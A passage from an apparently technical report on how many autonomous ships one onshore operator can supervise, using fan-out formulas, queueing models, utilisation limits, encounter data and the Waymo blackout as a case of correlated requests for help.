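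The corrected formula counts time in the queue twice. While one ship waits, the operator is working on another, and the formula includes those minutes both as the first ship's wait and as the second ship's interaction time. This may be one reason Crandall and Cummings found the formula's predictions too low. A wait caused by lost awareness is different, at least if the operator is idle, because nobody benefits from that time.

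### Ships that can wait and ships that can't

Mau and Dolan's view suits a ship holding its position safely. A survey vessel stopped in open water, with a working engine and no traffic nearby, loses an hour's work if the operator takes an hour to respond. The owner can compare that loss with the operator's wages, and may well decide that an extra vessel is worth having even if it sometimes sits idle.

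Cummings and Mitchell's view is much closer to the truth for a ship in an encounter, because the ship keeps moving towards the danger while it waits. Suppose three ships request help at once. One needs 5 minutes of the operator's time for a chart question, another needs 10 for an engine reading, and the third needs 20 for a crossing encounter that the operator must start on within 14 minutes. Taking the shortest jobs first gives a total wait of 20 minutes, but the operator reaches the encounter a minute too late. Taking the encounter first raises the total wait to 45 minutes but meets the deadline, so it is obviously the right choice. Mau and Dolan's method treats all jobs as equally important, but they suggest adding weights when some matter more.

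Even the corrected formula is too lenient for encounters, because an average wait of 10 minutes could consist of nine 5-minute waits and one 55-minute wait, which far exceeds a 14-minute deadline.

Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, make a similar distinction for cars that drive themselves except at roundabouts, where an operator has to steer. If the cars can't stop, they have to set off at intervals that keep any two from being in a roundabout at once, but if they can pull over, each can wait until the operator is free. Ships can sometimes slow down or wait in open water until the operator is ready for their port approach. This delay costs money but avoids a dangerous wait during the approach.

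Nickerson and Skiena also calculated how much the staggered departures reduce fan-out. Their measure, *effective fan-out*, is the number of vehicles multiplied by the time one vehicle needs for the route, divided by the time the whole group needs. If vehicles need an operator for 30% of the route, the simple formula gives a fan-out of 3.3. In simulations, effective fan-out was 2.8 when the vehicles took different routes and 2.3 when they all took the same one, which made it harder to keep the difficult stretches from overlapping in time. Ships that share one approach channel would probably face the larger reduction.

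When nothing has been planned, each vehicle that needs help must wait for the supervisor to finish with those ahead of it. Nickerson and Skiena cite an average of 161 seconds for interventions in remote driving. At that rate, if four vehicles need help at once, the last waits over eight minutes. With 20-minute interventions, the fourth ship would wait an hour.

A computer could list which ship the operator should take next, but operators may not follow the list, although Mau and Dolan assume they will. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues analyse experiments in which people received advice based on a demonstrably better way of selecting robots, yet performed no better. They suspect that people have difficulty following such advice in the form it is given. A centre that relies on a priority list should record how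 often operators depart from it and what happens to the ships that wait as a result.

### False alarms

False alarms also make an operator spend time on ships that need nothing. Elara, Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, revised fan-out to include this extra demand. They tested the revision with real and simulated football-playing humanoid robots, some steered by hand and some partly autonomous. The predicted fan-out dropped significantly in every case.

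In *Experimenting False Alarm Demand for Human Robot Interactions in Humanoid Soccer Robots* (2009), Elara, Wijesoma and colleagues used a measure called *false alarm demand*. It covers false positives, where the person attends to a robot that doesn't need it, and false negatives, where a robot needs attention and doesn't get it. They found that when these errors were common, a model that included them estimated the robots' performance better than the usual model.

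Adding the minutes wasted on false alarms to attention demand gives an estimate of their effect on fan-out. Suppose each ship raises one false alarm an hour and the operator needs 5 minutes to dismiss it. Near the coast, each ship's demand rises from 20 to 25 minutes an hour, and fan-out falls from 3 to 2.4, which means the operator can supervise only two ships. In open sea, demand rises from 4% to about 12% of the operator's time, and fan-out falls from 25 to eight. False alarms reduce fan-out most where real requests are rare, because there they can take more time than everything else the operator does.

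That comparison uses the same alarm rate everywhere, which is probably unrealistic. *Validating extended neglect tolerance model for human robot interactions* (2010), by the same team, compared two football tasks and found that false alarm demand rose with task complexity. If the same is true of ships, a centre will see more false alarms near the coast and can't use one rate for the whole voyage.

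To estimate this correction, the centre has to log the time spent on every alert and whether it led to any action, separately for each voyage phase. An alert that led to no action isn't necessarily false, because the operator may have seen a real hazard and correctly decided that the automation was handling it. Someone also has to review the alerts later, knowing what followed. On the *Viking Sky*, the 18 brief oil alarms would probably have been logged as false, hours before the generators shut down.

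False negatives are harder to find because they leave no alert, so the centre would need to search the ships' recordings for them. Any delay they cause may already be in the log as lost awareness. The centre should enter that delay under only one heading so that the same minutes don't reduce fan-out twice.

### When one ship makes work on another

Sometimes an order to one machine obliges the operator to attend to a second. Robotics researchers measure this as *coordination demand*, the share of a machine's neglect time that the operator has to spend on other machines to keep them in step with it:

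coordination demand = time spent keeping others in step / NT

The measure of dependence runs from 0, for independent machines, to 1. Two robots pushing one box, each steered by joystick, are at the upper end. As soon as the operator lets go of one, they have to move the other to match, which leaves no time for anything else. The basic formula would count each robot's neglect time as time available for a third robot.

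Cargo ships seldom work together so closely, but two ships of the same company may follow each other up a channel. If the operator slows the first, the second has to slow down too. Suppose each ship near the coast still needs 20 minutes of attention an hour, and each intervention on one requires another 5 minutes on the other. The coordination demand is only 5/40, or 0.125, but the pair now takes up 50 minutes of every hour, so a third coastal ship, which needs 20, no longer fits. The two ships could avoid the problem by sailing a few hours apart.

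*Towards quantifying false alarms for effective human robot interactions* (Elara, 2011) extends the false-alarm model to teams of independent and cooperating robots. The corrections for false alarms and for dependence between machines can add to each other. If a false alarm makes the operator stop the first ship in a channel, the ship behind it also has to slow down.

An ordinary log would record these 5 minutes as work on the second ship, without showing that the first ship had caused them. To show the cause, the centre would have to record a reason with each order, such as "slowed because the ship ahead slowed", and the name of the other ship. The minutes belong in the coordination demand of the ship that caused the work, but should count only once in the operator's total.

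Coordination demand doesn't cover ships that need help at the same time because of a shared cause, such as a gale. If no order to one ship creates work on another, their coordination demand is zero, even if ten of them need the operator within an hour.

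## Modelling the operator as a queue and setting a limit on utilisation

The corrected fan-out formula needs a wait time, which Cummings and Mitchell had to measure in an experiment. A queueing model can predict part of that wait from neglect and interaction times, before an owner assigns several ships to one operator. It treats the operator as a server, like the only cashier in a shop, and the ships' requests as customers. The model covers only the time a ship waits because the operator is busy with another ship, so any delay from lost awareness must be added separately.

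### Arrival rate, service time and utilisation

The model starts from two quantities. The *arrival rate*, λ, is the average number of requests per minute. The *service time*, S, is how long one request occupies the operator, which is the interaction time under another name. Multiplying the arrival rate by the mean service time, E[S], gives the utilisation:

ρ = λ × E[S]

If a request comes every 40 minutes on average and takes 20 minutes to handle, the utilisation is 20/40, or 50%. Allen (1975), in an introduction to queueing theory, calls this ratio the traffic intensity. With one operator, the ratio has to stay below 1, because otherwise work comes in faster than the operator can finish it and the queue keeps growing.

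Ships wait because requests are irregular. If requests came exactly every 40 minutes and each took exactly 20, no ship would wait. The usual assumption is that requests arrive at random, meaning that one is equally likely at any moment, whatever happened before. Half of the requests then arrive while the operator is busy.

### Why varied service times lengthen waits

A ship that asks for help may have to wait for the job in progress and for any requests already in the queue. The job in progress has on average R = E[S²]/(2E[S]) minutes left, and the chance that there is one is ρ. If W is the mean wait, the queue holds λW requests on average, and these take λW × E[S] = ρW minutes. So W = ρR + ρW, which rearranges to the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

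W = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

E[S²] is the average of the squared service times, so a few long jobs can dominate it. Take the log in which 80 of 100 requests last 5 minutes, 15 last 40 and five last 200. The mean is 20 minutes, but the waits are far longer than if every request took 20:

| Utilisation | Every request takes 20 minutes | Exponential times, mean 20 | Times from the log, mean 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
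| 50% | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 70% | 23 minutes | 47 minutes | 132 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 180 minutes | 509 minutes |

*Exponential* times are a standard assumption in queueing theory. Under this assumption, short jobs are common and long ones are rare, and a job that has already lasted an hour has the same expected time remaining as one that has just begun.

Waits in the log are long because ships often ask for help while the operator is busy with a long job. The five longest requests, at 200 minutes each, take up half of the operator's busy time. A ship that finds the operator busy therefore has an even chance of arriving during one of them, with an average of 100 minutes left to go. Shortening only those five requests would reduce waits much more than making every short request a minute quicker.

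### When the ships are few

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however many ships are already waiting. This is reasonable for a telephone helpline with thousands of customers, but an operator with three ships can have at most three requests open, because a ship sends no new request while it is waiting or while the operator is working on it.

Near the coast, each ship in the hypothetical fleet would need the operator once every 60 minutes if it never had to wait. Three ships would then create 60 minutes of work an hour, for which the formula gives an infinite wait. This is impossible, because no more than two ships can ever be in the queue.

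Engineers developed the *finite-population model* for this kind of problem, with a repairer who looks after a fixed set of factory machines. Let N be the number of ships and n the number that need the operator, including the one the operator is working on. Each of the remaining N − n ships asks at a rate of 1/NT, and the operator finishes jobs at a rate of 1/IT. In the long run, the fleet goes from n to n + 1 ships in need as often as it goes back, so with r = IT/NT

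P(n + 1) = P(n) × (N − n) × r

P(n) is the share of the time in which exactly n ships need the operator. Applying this step repeatedly gives every P(n) as a multiple of P0, the share of the time in which no ship does. The shares must add up to 1, so

P0 = 1 / Σ [N!/(N − n)!] × rⁿ  (n = 0 to N)

U = 1 − P0

where U is the utilisation. Each ship goes through a cycle of NT + W + IT minutes and makes one request in it, so N ships make N requests per cycle. The operator completes U/IT requests a minute. These rates must be equal, which gives the mean wait:

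W = N × IT/U − NT − IT

For three coastal ships, r is 20/40 = 0.5, and the terms in the sum are 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.75. They add up to 4.75, so the operator is free 21% of the time and busy 79%. The mean wait is 60/0.789 − 60, or 16 minutes.

A ship that asks for help has a 60% chance of finding the operator busy. This is lower than 79% because only the other two ships can hold it up, so the 60% comes from running the model with two ships.

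These results require exponentially distributed interaction times. The neglect times can follow any distribution with the same average, as long as the ships need attention independently of one another and the average doesn't change during the shift.

Variable service times also lengthen waits in a small fleet, though by less. With two coastal ships and random requests, the mean wait is about 4 minutes if every request takes exactly 20 minutes, 7 minutes with exponential times and 10 minutes with the times from the log. Utilisation falls from 62% to 60% and then 57%, because ships that wait longer make fewer requests. A centre that tracked only utilisation would therefore miss the longer waits and could take the lower figure for an improvement.

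### Late answers from an operator who is seldom busy

In the crossing encounter described earlier, the deadline was 14 minutes away and the operator needed four minutes to give the first useful order. The operator therefore had to start within 10 minutes. The last column of this table gives the chance of missing that limit, with exponential times throughout:

| Fleet | Utilisation | Requests that find the operator busy | Mean wait | Operator starts after more than 10 minutes |
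|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 coastal ships | 60% | 33% | 7 minutes | 20% |
| 3 coastal ships | 79% | 60% | 16 minutes | 42% |
| 4 coastal ships | 90% | 79% | 28 minutes | 63% |
| 3 open-sea ships | 12% | 8% | 2 minutes | 5% |
| 10 open-sea ships | 39% | 35% | 10 minutes | 25% |
| 18 open-sea ships | 68% | 65% | 30 minutes | 53% |
| 25 open-sea ships | 88% | 85% | 70 minutes | 78% |

An operator supervising ten ships in open sea is idle for more than half of the shift, yet a quarter of the requests wait longer than 10 minutes. The mean wait is 10 minutes, but nearly two thirds of the requests get an immediate answer and the rest wait 29 minutes on average. In a fleet of three coastal ships, the requests that have to wait do so for slightly less time, 27 minutes on average. Low utilisation reduces the chance that a request arrives while the operator is busy, but doesn't shorten the job already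 in progress.

The operator could supervise three ships if every request in open sea were as urgent as the crossing encounter and the owner accepted one late start in 20. The simple fan-out formula gives 25 ships. Many requests in open sea will allow more time than the crossing encounter, so a limit of three is probably too strict, but the owner can only find a better number by working out how much time each kind of request allows.

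The predicted waits are also sensitive to errors in the interaction time. If requests near the coast took 25 minutes instead of 20, an increase of 25%, the mean wait with three ships would rise by 45%, from 16 minutes to 23.

### Where the 70% limit comes from

Researchers who study drones and air traffic often say that an operator should be busy no more than about 70% of the time. For the invented fleet, this limit would allow two ships near the coast and 18 in open sea.

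Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, trace the limit on utilisation to work by Schmidt in 1978. Schmidt used simulations of air traffic control to estimate service times, put these into a queueing model, and found that the average delay to a task rose rapidly as utilisation increased from 65% to 75%.

In almost any queue, the mean wait rises increasingly steeply with utilisation. With random arrivals and exponentially distributed service times, it is 1.9 service times at 65% utilisation, 3 at 75% and 5.7 at 85%, with no threshold at 70%. The utilisation at which delays become unacceptable depends on how long the jobs take and how long they can wait. At 70%, the mean wait is 2.3 service times, which is 23 seconds for ten-second tasks and 47 minutes for 20-minute interventions on a ship.

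Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had people redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight to new targets while doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. Lee and colleagues report that performance fell significantly when participants were busy more than 70% of the time, and that the effect appeared again in a later experiment with people directing several drones. This is better evidence for a limit on people than a queueing model gives, because it concerns how well they did the work, not only how long the work waited.

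Drone researchers then used the limit as a design rule. In a simulation of one operator supervising a team of identical drones, they ruled out any team size that pushed the operator's utilisation above 70%, which allowed five drones but excluded six and seven. This result doesn't further support the limit, because the researchers had assumed it.

They also ran an online experiment, which does provide some evidence. Seventy-four people each supervised five simulated drones and underwater vehicles for ten minutes, identifying objects in camera images and steering the vehicles around threats. The researchers divided each session into four periods and compared scores at different levels of utilisation:

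- People who were busy 80–90% of the time scored lower than those busy 70–80%, 60–70% or 40–50% of the time.
- People who were busy 60–70% of the time scored higher than those busy 70–80% of the time, but also higher than those busy only 30–40%.

This fits a limit near 70% quite well. The low score at 30–40% is harder to interpret, because an operator who does less may also find fewer objects.

Lee and colleagues also measured how often people made errors at different levels of utilisation. They had 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, in bouts of work separated by breaks of about 8 to 30 seconds. Utilisation started low after each break and climbed to 90% by the end of the bout. The chance of an error rose steadily with it:

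error probability = 0.235 + 0.136 × utilisation

This gives 28% at a utilisation of one third, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. The increase is statistically clear but modest. Lee and colleagues describe it with a straight line, which has no step at 70%, but they fitted no other shape. Their method also can't separate the effect of utilisation from that of time since the last break.

### How far the limit applies to ships

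People doing a rapid series of short tasks tend to do worse when they are busy most of the time, and 70% utilisation is a reasonable point at which to start worrying. The evidence does not support the stronger claim usually made, and there are several reasons not to treat 70% as a general limit for ships.

First, no trial lasted more than 20 minutes. Lee and colleagues point out that 70% of 20 minutes can mean one 14-minute stretch of work and a six-minute break, or two seven-minute stretches, each followed by a three-minute break. They found no sign that the effects accumulated from one stretch to the next, but on a 12-hour shift, 70% could mean more than eight hours of uninterrupted work.

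Second, people measure utilisation differently. The online experiment counted only the time participants spent actively using the display, not the time they spent watching it. Someone who was busy 70% of the time by that measure may have been concentrating for the whole ten minutes. Watching is a large part of an onshore operator's job, so an owner who leaves it out will record an acceptable utilisation for an operator who has no spare time.

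Third, utilisation counts work that the operator can interrupt the same as work that has to continue. Suppose an operator has six ships in open sea, whose requests take 24% of the time, and also spends five minutes of every hour checking each ship. Total utilisation is then 74%, but if the operator can break off a check as soon as a request arrives, the mean wait for requests is less than five minutes. Two coastal ships that get no checks keep the operator busy only 60% of the time, but the mean wait for their requests is almost seven minutes.

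Service times may also change with the workload. In the online experiment, the average image search took 24.4 seconds in a team where people were busy 64% of the time, and 27.6 seconds in one where they were busy 54% of the time. The researchers suggest that people with more time allowed themselves to search longer. In another experiment, on long missions with little to do, operators with different workloads tended to be busy for a similar share of the time. Both findings suggest that a centre needs to know more than how busy its operators look to work out how many more ships they could supervise.

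Most importantly, an operator with ships in open sea is likely to be busy far less than 70% of the time, and the evidence is thinnest at such low levels. The online experiment also recorded how long people took to notice a new threat. In one type of team, those who were busy 30–40% of the time took longer than those busy 40–70%, as one would expect if people with little to do stop paying attention. In another type of team, the 30–40% group was faster than the 60–70% group. Ten minutes is too short for anyone to get very bored, so neither result is much evidence of how people would perform on a quiet night shift.

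A ship owner could still use 70% utilisation as a warning that operators may be overloaded, provided it is measured over about an hour and includes time spent watching. It doesn't limit how long ships wait, which requires a separate limit, such as a maximum share of urgent requests that may miss their deadline.

### Taking urgent requests first

So far, the operator has taken requests in the order they arrived. Suppose that random requests keep an operator busy 50% of the time, that a quarter of them are urgent, and that both kinds take 20 minutes on average, with exponential times. The operator could let urgent requests jump the queue but finish the current job first, or could also interrupt a routine job and resume it later:

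| Order of service | Mean wait, urgent | Mean wait, routine |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Urgent first, without interrupting | 11 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Urgent first, interrupting routine jobs | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |

The routine waits in the last row include the time a ship is set aside during an interruption. The average wait over all requests is 20 minutes in every row, so giving some ships priority only moves the waiting to others. This is worthwhile if routine requests can wait. The share of urgent requests that wait more than 10 minutes falls from 39% under first come, first served to 32% under priority without interruptions and 8% under priority with interruptions.

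Jumping the queue and interrupting each shorten the mean urgent wait by about nine minutes. But interrupting prevents far more of the waits over 10 minutes, because without it an urgent request still has to wait for the job already in progress. The calculation assumes that the operator can leave and resume a job without losing time. In practice, the operator has to work out the first ship's situation again on returning to it, and some jobs, such as a port approach, can't be set aside. Priority also doesn't help when two urgent requests arrive together.

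Queueing models of a remote operations centre for merchant ships are hard to find, and may not exist yet. *Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels* (2024) describes the operators' main functions and workflow, which such a model would need, and notes that the literature usually omits them.

The nearest equivalent is a simulation of small boats in Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*. The boats monitor water autonomously and share one operator. When a boat has a problem, it can join the queue for the operator or try to manage alone. The chance that it fails without help is 90% if its battery is running low, 40% if it has to cross a dangerous area and 20% if it is about to lose its connection. A failure takes the operator longer to fix than the original problem.

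In the classic version of this model, a customer joins a queue of n others if the reward for service, R, covers the cost of the expected wait:

R − n × C/μ ≥ 0

C is the cost of waiting per unit of time, and μ is the server's rate of work. Raeissi and Farinelli point out that the formula leaves out the penalty for failing without help. They therefore had the boats learn by trial and error when to join the queue, based on the type of problem and the queue's length. This reduced the boats' total idle time by up to 68% compared with a first-come, first-served queue that every boat joined.

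A ship could use the same approach for a weak data link that is likely to recover by itself. The approach would be much too risky in an encounter, where a failed attempt does more than waste the operator's time. The simulation also assumes that a boat always detects its own problem, but an owner can't assume this of a ship.

### Several operators sharing a fleet

Sharing ships between operators can shorten waits, because one operator may be free when another is busy. Suppose two operators each have ten ships in open sea. With separate fleets, the mean wait is 10 minutes and 35% of requests have to wait. If they share all twenty ships and whoever is free takes the next request, the mean wait falls to 3 minutes and only 20% of requests have to wait, while each operator does the same amount of work as before.

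This assumes that either operator can deal with any ship equally quickly. But an operator responsible for twenty ships will probably know each of them less well. If that adds 5 minutes to every request, the mean wait in the shared fleet is 6 minutes, and the operator then spends the extra 5 minutes getting to know the ship's situation. The ship gets useful attention after about 11 minutes on average, slightly later than with separate fleets. Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how quickly an operator can understand an unfamiliar ship.

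Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, favour a flexible version of sharing. *JIP Autonomous Shipping* (van den Broek, 2019) sets no fixed number of ships per operator. It recommends that a colleague, in the same centre or another, take over an operator's other ships when one ship needs the operator's full attention, for instance in a busy harbour.

An operator can hand ships to a colleague only if the colleague has enough spare capacity. Suppose two operators each supervise two coastal ships, and one ship suddenly needs its operator's full attention. If the other operator takes over the remaining ship, the mean wait for that operator's ships rises from 7 minutes to 16. If both had started with three ships, the colleague would end up with five, and the mean wait would be 44 minutes. A centre that plans to rely on such transfers therefore can't load every operator to the limit.

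*Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* (2022), also from TNO, goes further with a many-to-many arrangement, in which several operators supervise a fleet together. An algorithm assigns tasks to match each operator's load to what that person can handle. The design assumes that ships no longer need permanent supervision and that people intervene only in extreme and very rare situations. Queues should then be short anyway, unless one event affects several ships.

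Two simulations of drone operators show how researchers could study such a team before building a centre. *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles* treats each operator as a server and assigns events to operators according to the team's structure and the current situation. The model was designed to help determine whether a team achieves as much as its members would separately. *A discrete event simulation model for unstructured supervisory control of unmanned vehicles* extends the queueing approach to several operators because few models could predict how operators perform together.

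Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tested sharing with real people in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*. Sixteen participants worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, searching simulated buildings for bombs. Half of the individuals and pairs had six robots. The rest had eight more for clearing mines and could divide the work between them.

People in pairs each kept over 35% fewer robots active than people working alone, but Whetten and colleagues found no significant drop in bombs found per person. With fourteen robots, people in pairs also answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported 27% less time pressure. The researchers take this as a sign that sharing left people with spare capacity. Part of the drop in active robots follows from the design, however, because people working alone kept an average of 3.47 of their six robots active, and two people sharing six robots could not both do that.

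Whetten and colleagues then used a simulation to estimate how much spare capacity is best. Total performance was highest when the operator used 50% of their capacity, below the 70% limit. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one operator with ten, even after a 20% deduction for the effort of communicating.

The 50% figure depends on an assumption that suits robots better than ships. In the simulation, a robot's performance rises while a person attends to it and declines afterwards, so an operator with time to spare can keep every robot near its best. A ship in open sea doesn't perform better because someone checks it more often. Spare capacity helps ships mainly because someone is free when a request comes, and the queueing model already accounts for that.

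### Staffing by adding up task hours

Shipping companies can also estimate staff numbers without a queueing model, by adding up the hours of work. Rizvanolli and John (2025), in *Next Generation Maritime Workforce Planning*, describe a computer framework that lists the tasks of a voyage, with the time and qualifications each one needs. It then assigns the tasks to people in a half-hourly schedule that complies with the rules on rest.

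They applied it to a 100-metre container ship with a crew of 11. Moving the navigational watch ashore required three officers in the centre, while nine people stayed on board. Those nine included two deck officers, whom the ship still needed for jobs such as supervising the pilot's boarding. This raised the total from 11 people to 12, so any saving would have to come from sharing the officers ashore among several ships.

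This kind of schedule works well for voyage planning, routine checks and port approaches, which the centre can plan in advance. It is much less suitable for requests. In open sea, each ship in the invented fleet takes 4% of an operator's time, so ten ships add up to 4.8 hours of work in a 12-hour shift. This is close to the 39% utilisation from the queueing model, but it does not show that a quarter of the requests will wait more than 10 minutes.

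Rizvanolli and John recognise that totals can mislead, and warn that the centre's workload would increase substantially if two ships reached port at the same time. They recommend scheduling algorithms for centres with several ships. These could spread out predictable peaks, but the centre also has to check who will be free to answer unpredictable requests in each part of the schedule.

Suppose the operator with ten open-sea ships also has to guide an eleventh into port, which takes two uninterrupted hours. The total workload is now 6.8 hours in a 12-hour shift, or 57%, so it passes the summed-hours test and stays under the 70% limit. But there is a 92% chance that at least one of the ten ships will ask for help during the port approach, and that ship could wait for most of the two hours. The centre therefore needs a second person for the port approach.

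## Testing whether the models hold when ships need help at the same time

An owner who has calculated a fan-out, corrected it for waits and put the fleet through a queueing model still assumes that requests come at a steady average rate, that the ships are independent, that interventions are short compared with neglect times, and that waiting delays a ship without endangering it. These assumptions are fairly safe for simulated robots in a maze, but each holds for ships only in some waters.

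### Encounter rates in open sea and busy water

A ship's need for help depends partly on the traffic around it, and tracking records show how much that traffic varies. Most large ships broadcast their position, speed and course by radio every few seconds through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so researchers on shore can count encounters between ships.

In 13 days of AIS records from Norwegian waters, 9,180 pairs of commercial ships were on course to pass within three times their combined length of each other. Only 1,055 were outside the baseline, a line joining the outermost points of the coast and its islands. Almost nine in ten pairs were close to land, although most of the water is farther out. Location also affects how ships meet. *Bow Crossing Range Correlation of Small Vessels* (2022), which covers the Danish straits, the western Baltic and the North Sea, finds that ships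 cross ahead of one another mainly in coastal shipping and narrow passages.

In *Classifying Ship Encounters to Monitor Traffic Safety on the North Sea*, van Iperen (2015) counted over half a million encounters between merchant ships on the Dutch North Sea in three months, or more than 5,500 a day. Two moving ships have an encounter when they are expected to pass within three nautical miles of each other in the next 20 minutes. One busy junction north of the island of Vlieland had 3,152 encounters in May 2010, about one every 14 minutes. In 371 of them, or one every two hours, the ships were at some point in the last nine minutes on course to pass within half a mile of each other.

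These counts describe a stretch of water, but an owner needs a rate per ship. Each encounter involves two ships, so the rate is twice the number of encounters divided by the total hours ships spent in the area. If ships spend a total of 200 hours a day at the junction, each would have about one encounter an hour by the wide definition and one every eight hours by the narrow one. An owner who borrows a published rate has to check which definition it is based on.

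Even a correct rate can go out of date when traffic patterns change. The Dutch authorities rearranged the shipping routes on 1 August 2013, and van Iperen found fewer exceptional crossing and head-on encounters in the following year. Neglect times measured before the change would no longer have been accurate.

Encounters also differ from requests because the automation handles some of them alone. The Nippon Foundation's *5th Demonstration Test of Fully Autonomous Ship Navigation Successfully Completed* (2022) describes a voyage by the 95-metre container ship *Suzaku* between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay in Japan. The foundation's *Crewless Containership Conducts the World’s First Test Run in Congested Waters* reports that about 500 ships a day come and go in Tokyo Bay, compared with roughly 320 in the Straits of Malacca. On the 20-hour outward voyage, the *Suzaku* made 107 avoidance manoeuvres,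 or about one every 11 minutes. The automatic system was in use for 97.4% of that time, so people steered for about half an hour.

If the automation had asked for help with one manoeuvre in five, a request would have come every 56 minutes, close to the rate assumed for the invented fleet near the coast. If it had asked for help with one in a hundred, the interval would have been almost 19 hours. Traffic data alone therefore isn't enough to estimate a neglect time. Neither is the *Suzaku*'s half hour of manual steering, because a crew was on board and could watch throughout.

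In open sea, a steady rate of requests is a reasonable approximation for days at a time, but it fails when a ship nears land. In the invented fleet, neglect time then falls from 480 minutes to 40, so a ship that is not already waiting for help requests it twelve times as often. A junction or a fishing fleet can raise the rate further.

### Ten ships within the limit on average

Averaging over the whole voyage hides these changes. Each ship in the invented fleet has an average attention demand of 0.069. The load from ten ships is the sum of their demands, so it averages 0.69, just within the 70% limit on utilisation.

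The load at a given moment depends on k, the number of ships near the coast. Ten ships in open sea create a load of 0.4, and each one that moves to the coast adds 1/3 − 0.04:

load = 0.4 + 0.293 × k

If each ship is near the coast one tenth of the time, independently of the others, k follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = [10! / (k! × (10 − k)!)] × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ

The first three values are:

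- P(0) = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349
- P(1) = 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.387
- P(2) = 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ = 0.194

The load exceeds 0.7 when two or more ships are near the coast, which happens 26% of the time (1 − 0.349 − 0.387 = 0.264). It exceeds 1 when three or more are near the coast, which happens 7% of the time (0.264 − 0.194 = 0.070).

The finite-population model can show what this does to the waits. The last column below gives the share of requests from coastal ships that the operator starts on after more than 10 minutes, the limit in the crossing encounter:

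| Ships near the coast | Share of the time | Load | Coastal requests started too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.40 | – |
| 1 | 39% | 0.69 | 25% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.99 | 45% |
| 3 | 6% | 1.28 | 64% |
| 4 | 1% | 1.57 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.87 | 89% |

An owner who plans for the average of one ship near the coast would expect a quarter of coastal requests to start too late. Across all the situations in the table, roughly 40% do. Requests are concentrated in the busiest hours because more ships are in difficult water then. The load is above 1 for 7% of the time, and about 14% of requests arrive during those periods.

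Suppose five of the ten ships are bound for the same port and arrive on one tide. The load is 5 × 1/3 + 5 × 0.04 = 1.87. If the ships moved independently, five or more would be near the coast for only about 14 hours a year. If the five always travel together, they are all near the coast a tenth of the time, or 36 days a year.

The mean load is still 0.69, and the time spent above 0.7 falls from 26% to 17% because the ships' coastal hours overlap instead of being spread out. But the time above 1 rises from 7% to 11%, so a centre that counted only the hours above 0.7 would conclude that clustering had helped.

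### What brings requests together

Tides are the most predictable cause of ships needing help at the same time. In many ports high water comes about every twelve and a half hours, and deep-draught ships may be able to enter only around then, so ships that left different harbours on different days wait for the same two hours of deep water.

Straits have a similar effect. *Protocol before progress* (Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, 2026) describes how the Danish straits compress through traffic into narrow channels that ferries cross. In one control scheme by Rødseth and colleagues, the automation alerts the operator to step in when traffic becomes too dense. Two of a company's ships in the same strait will probably reach that limit within minutes of each other, even if neither affects the other.

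Weather can also affect ships that are far apart. Porathe, citing the accident investigators' interim report, writes that the *Viking Sky* lost power because its oil tanks were only 28–40% full and the ship's rolling sloshed the oil around. If a company's ships all carried too little oil, they could sail for years without trouble and then lose power in the same storm.

Shared software can create the same kind of hidden weakness. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had's study tested models that predict where a ship will go next, using one month of records from Danish waters and one from the US Gulf Coast. In parts of the region withheld from their training, two models that used absolute map positions made errors five to eight times as large as those from assuming that every ship keeps its course and speed. A fleet that relied on such a model could work well on its usual routes but produce a rush of requests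 for help, or of undetected problems, after its owner moved it to a new route.

A communications fault differs from the other causes because it also stops the operator from helping. Porathe (2021) points out that if the link to a ship fails, the operator loses the camera and radar pictures and can't get commands through. A simulated picture built partly from shore-based data could keep the operator informed for a while, but it gradually drifts from what is happening. If one satellite serves twenty ships, losing its link may leave all twenty without supervision at once. Their requests reach the centre together when the link returns.

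### The San Francisco blackout

Driverless taxis in San Francisco provide a well-documented example of one cause producing many requests for help. On 20 December 2025 a power failure affected nearly a third of the city and put out many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its taxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a taxi would sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it could go.

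Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The first lights failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for confirmation. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

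It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The blackout had also reached Waymo's own premises, so from about 3 pm the company was calling cars back. A gale or power failure could likewise hit a remote operations centre and its ships at the same time.

The company explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the same procedure had worked in smaller outages. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even a small share of doubtful cases was enough to create a backlog. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some taxis blocked others, so clearing the jam might have required moving particular cars first. It suggests that this is difficult if remote workers handle each car independently.

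Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. A centre supervising ships could copy both. For example, after the first ship in a gale reports a problem, the operator could send one instruction to the others. This would help when many ships send the same harmless request, but it would do little if five ships each had a different engine fault.

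Ships are fewer and farther apart than taxis, so a remote operations centre is unlikely to receive hundreds of requests in an evening. But it may have only one or two operators awake, and five requests would overload them.

### Long interventions and short neglect times

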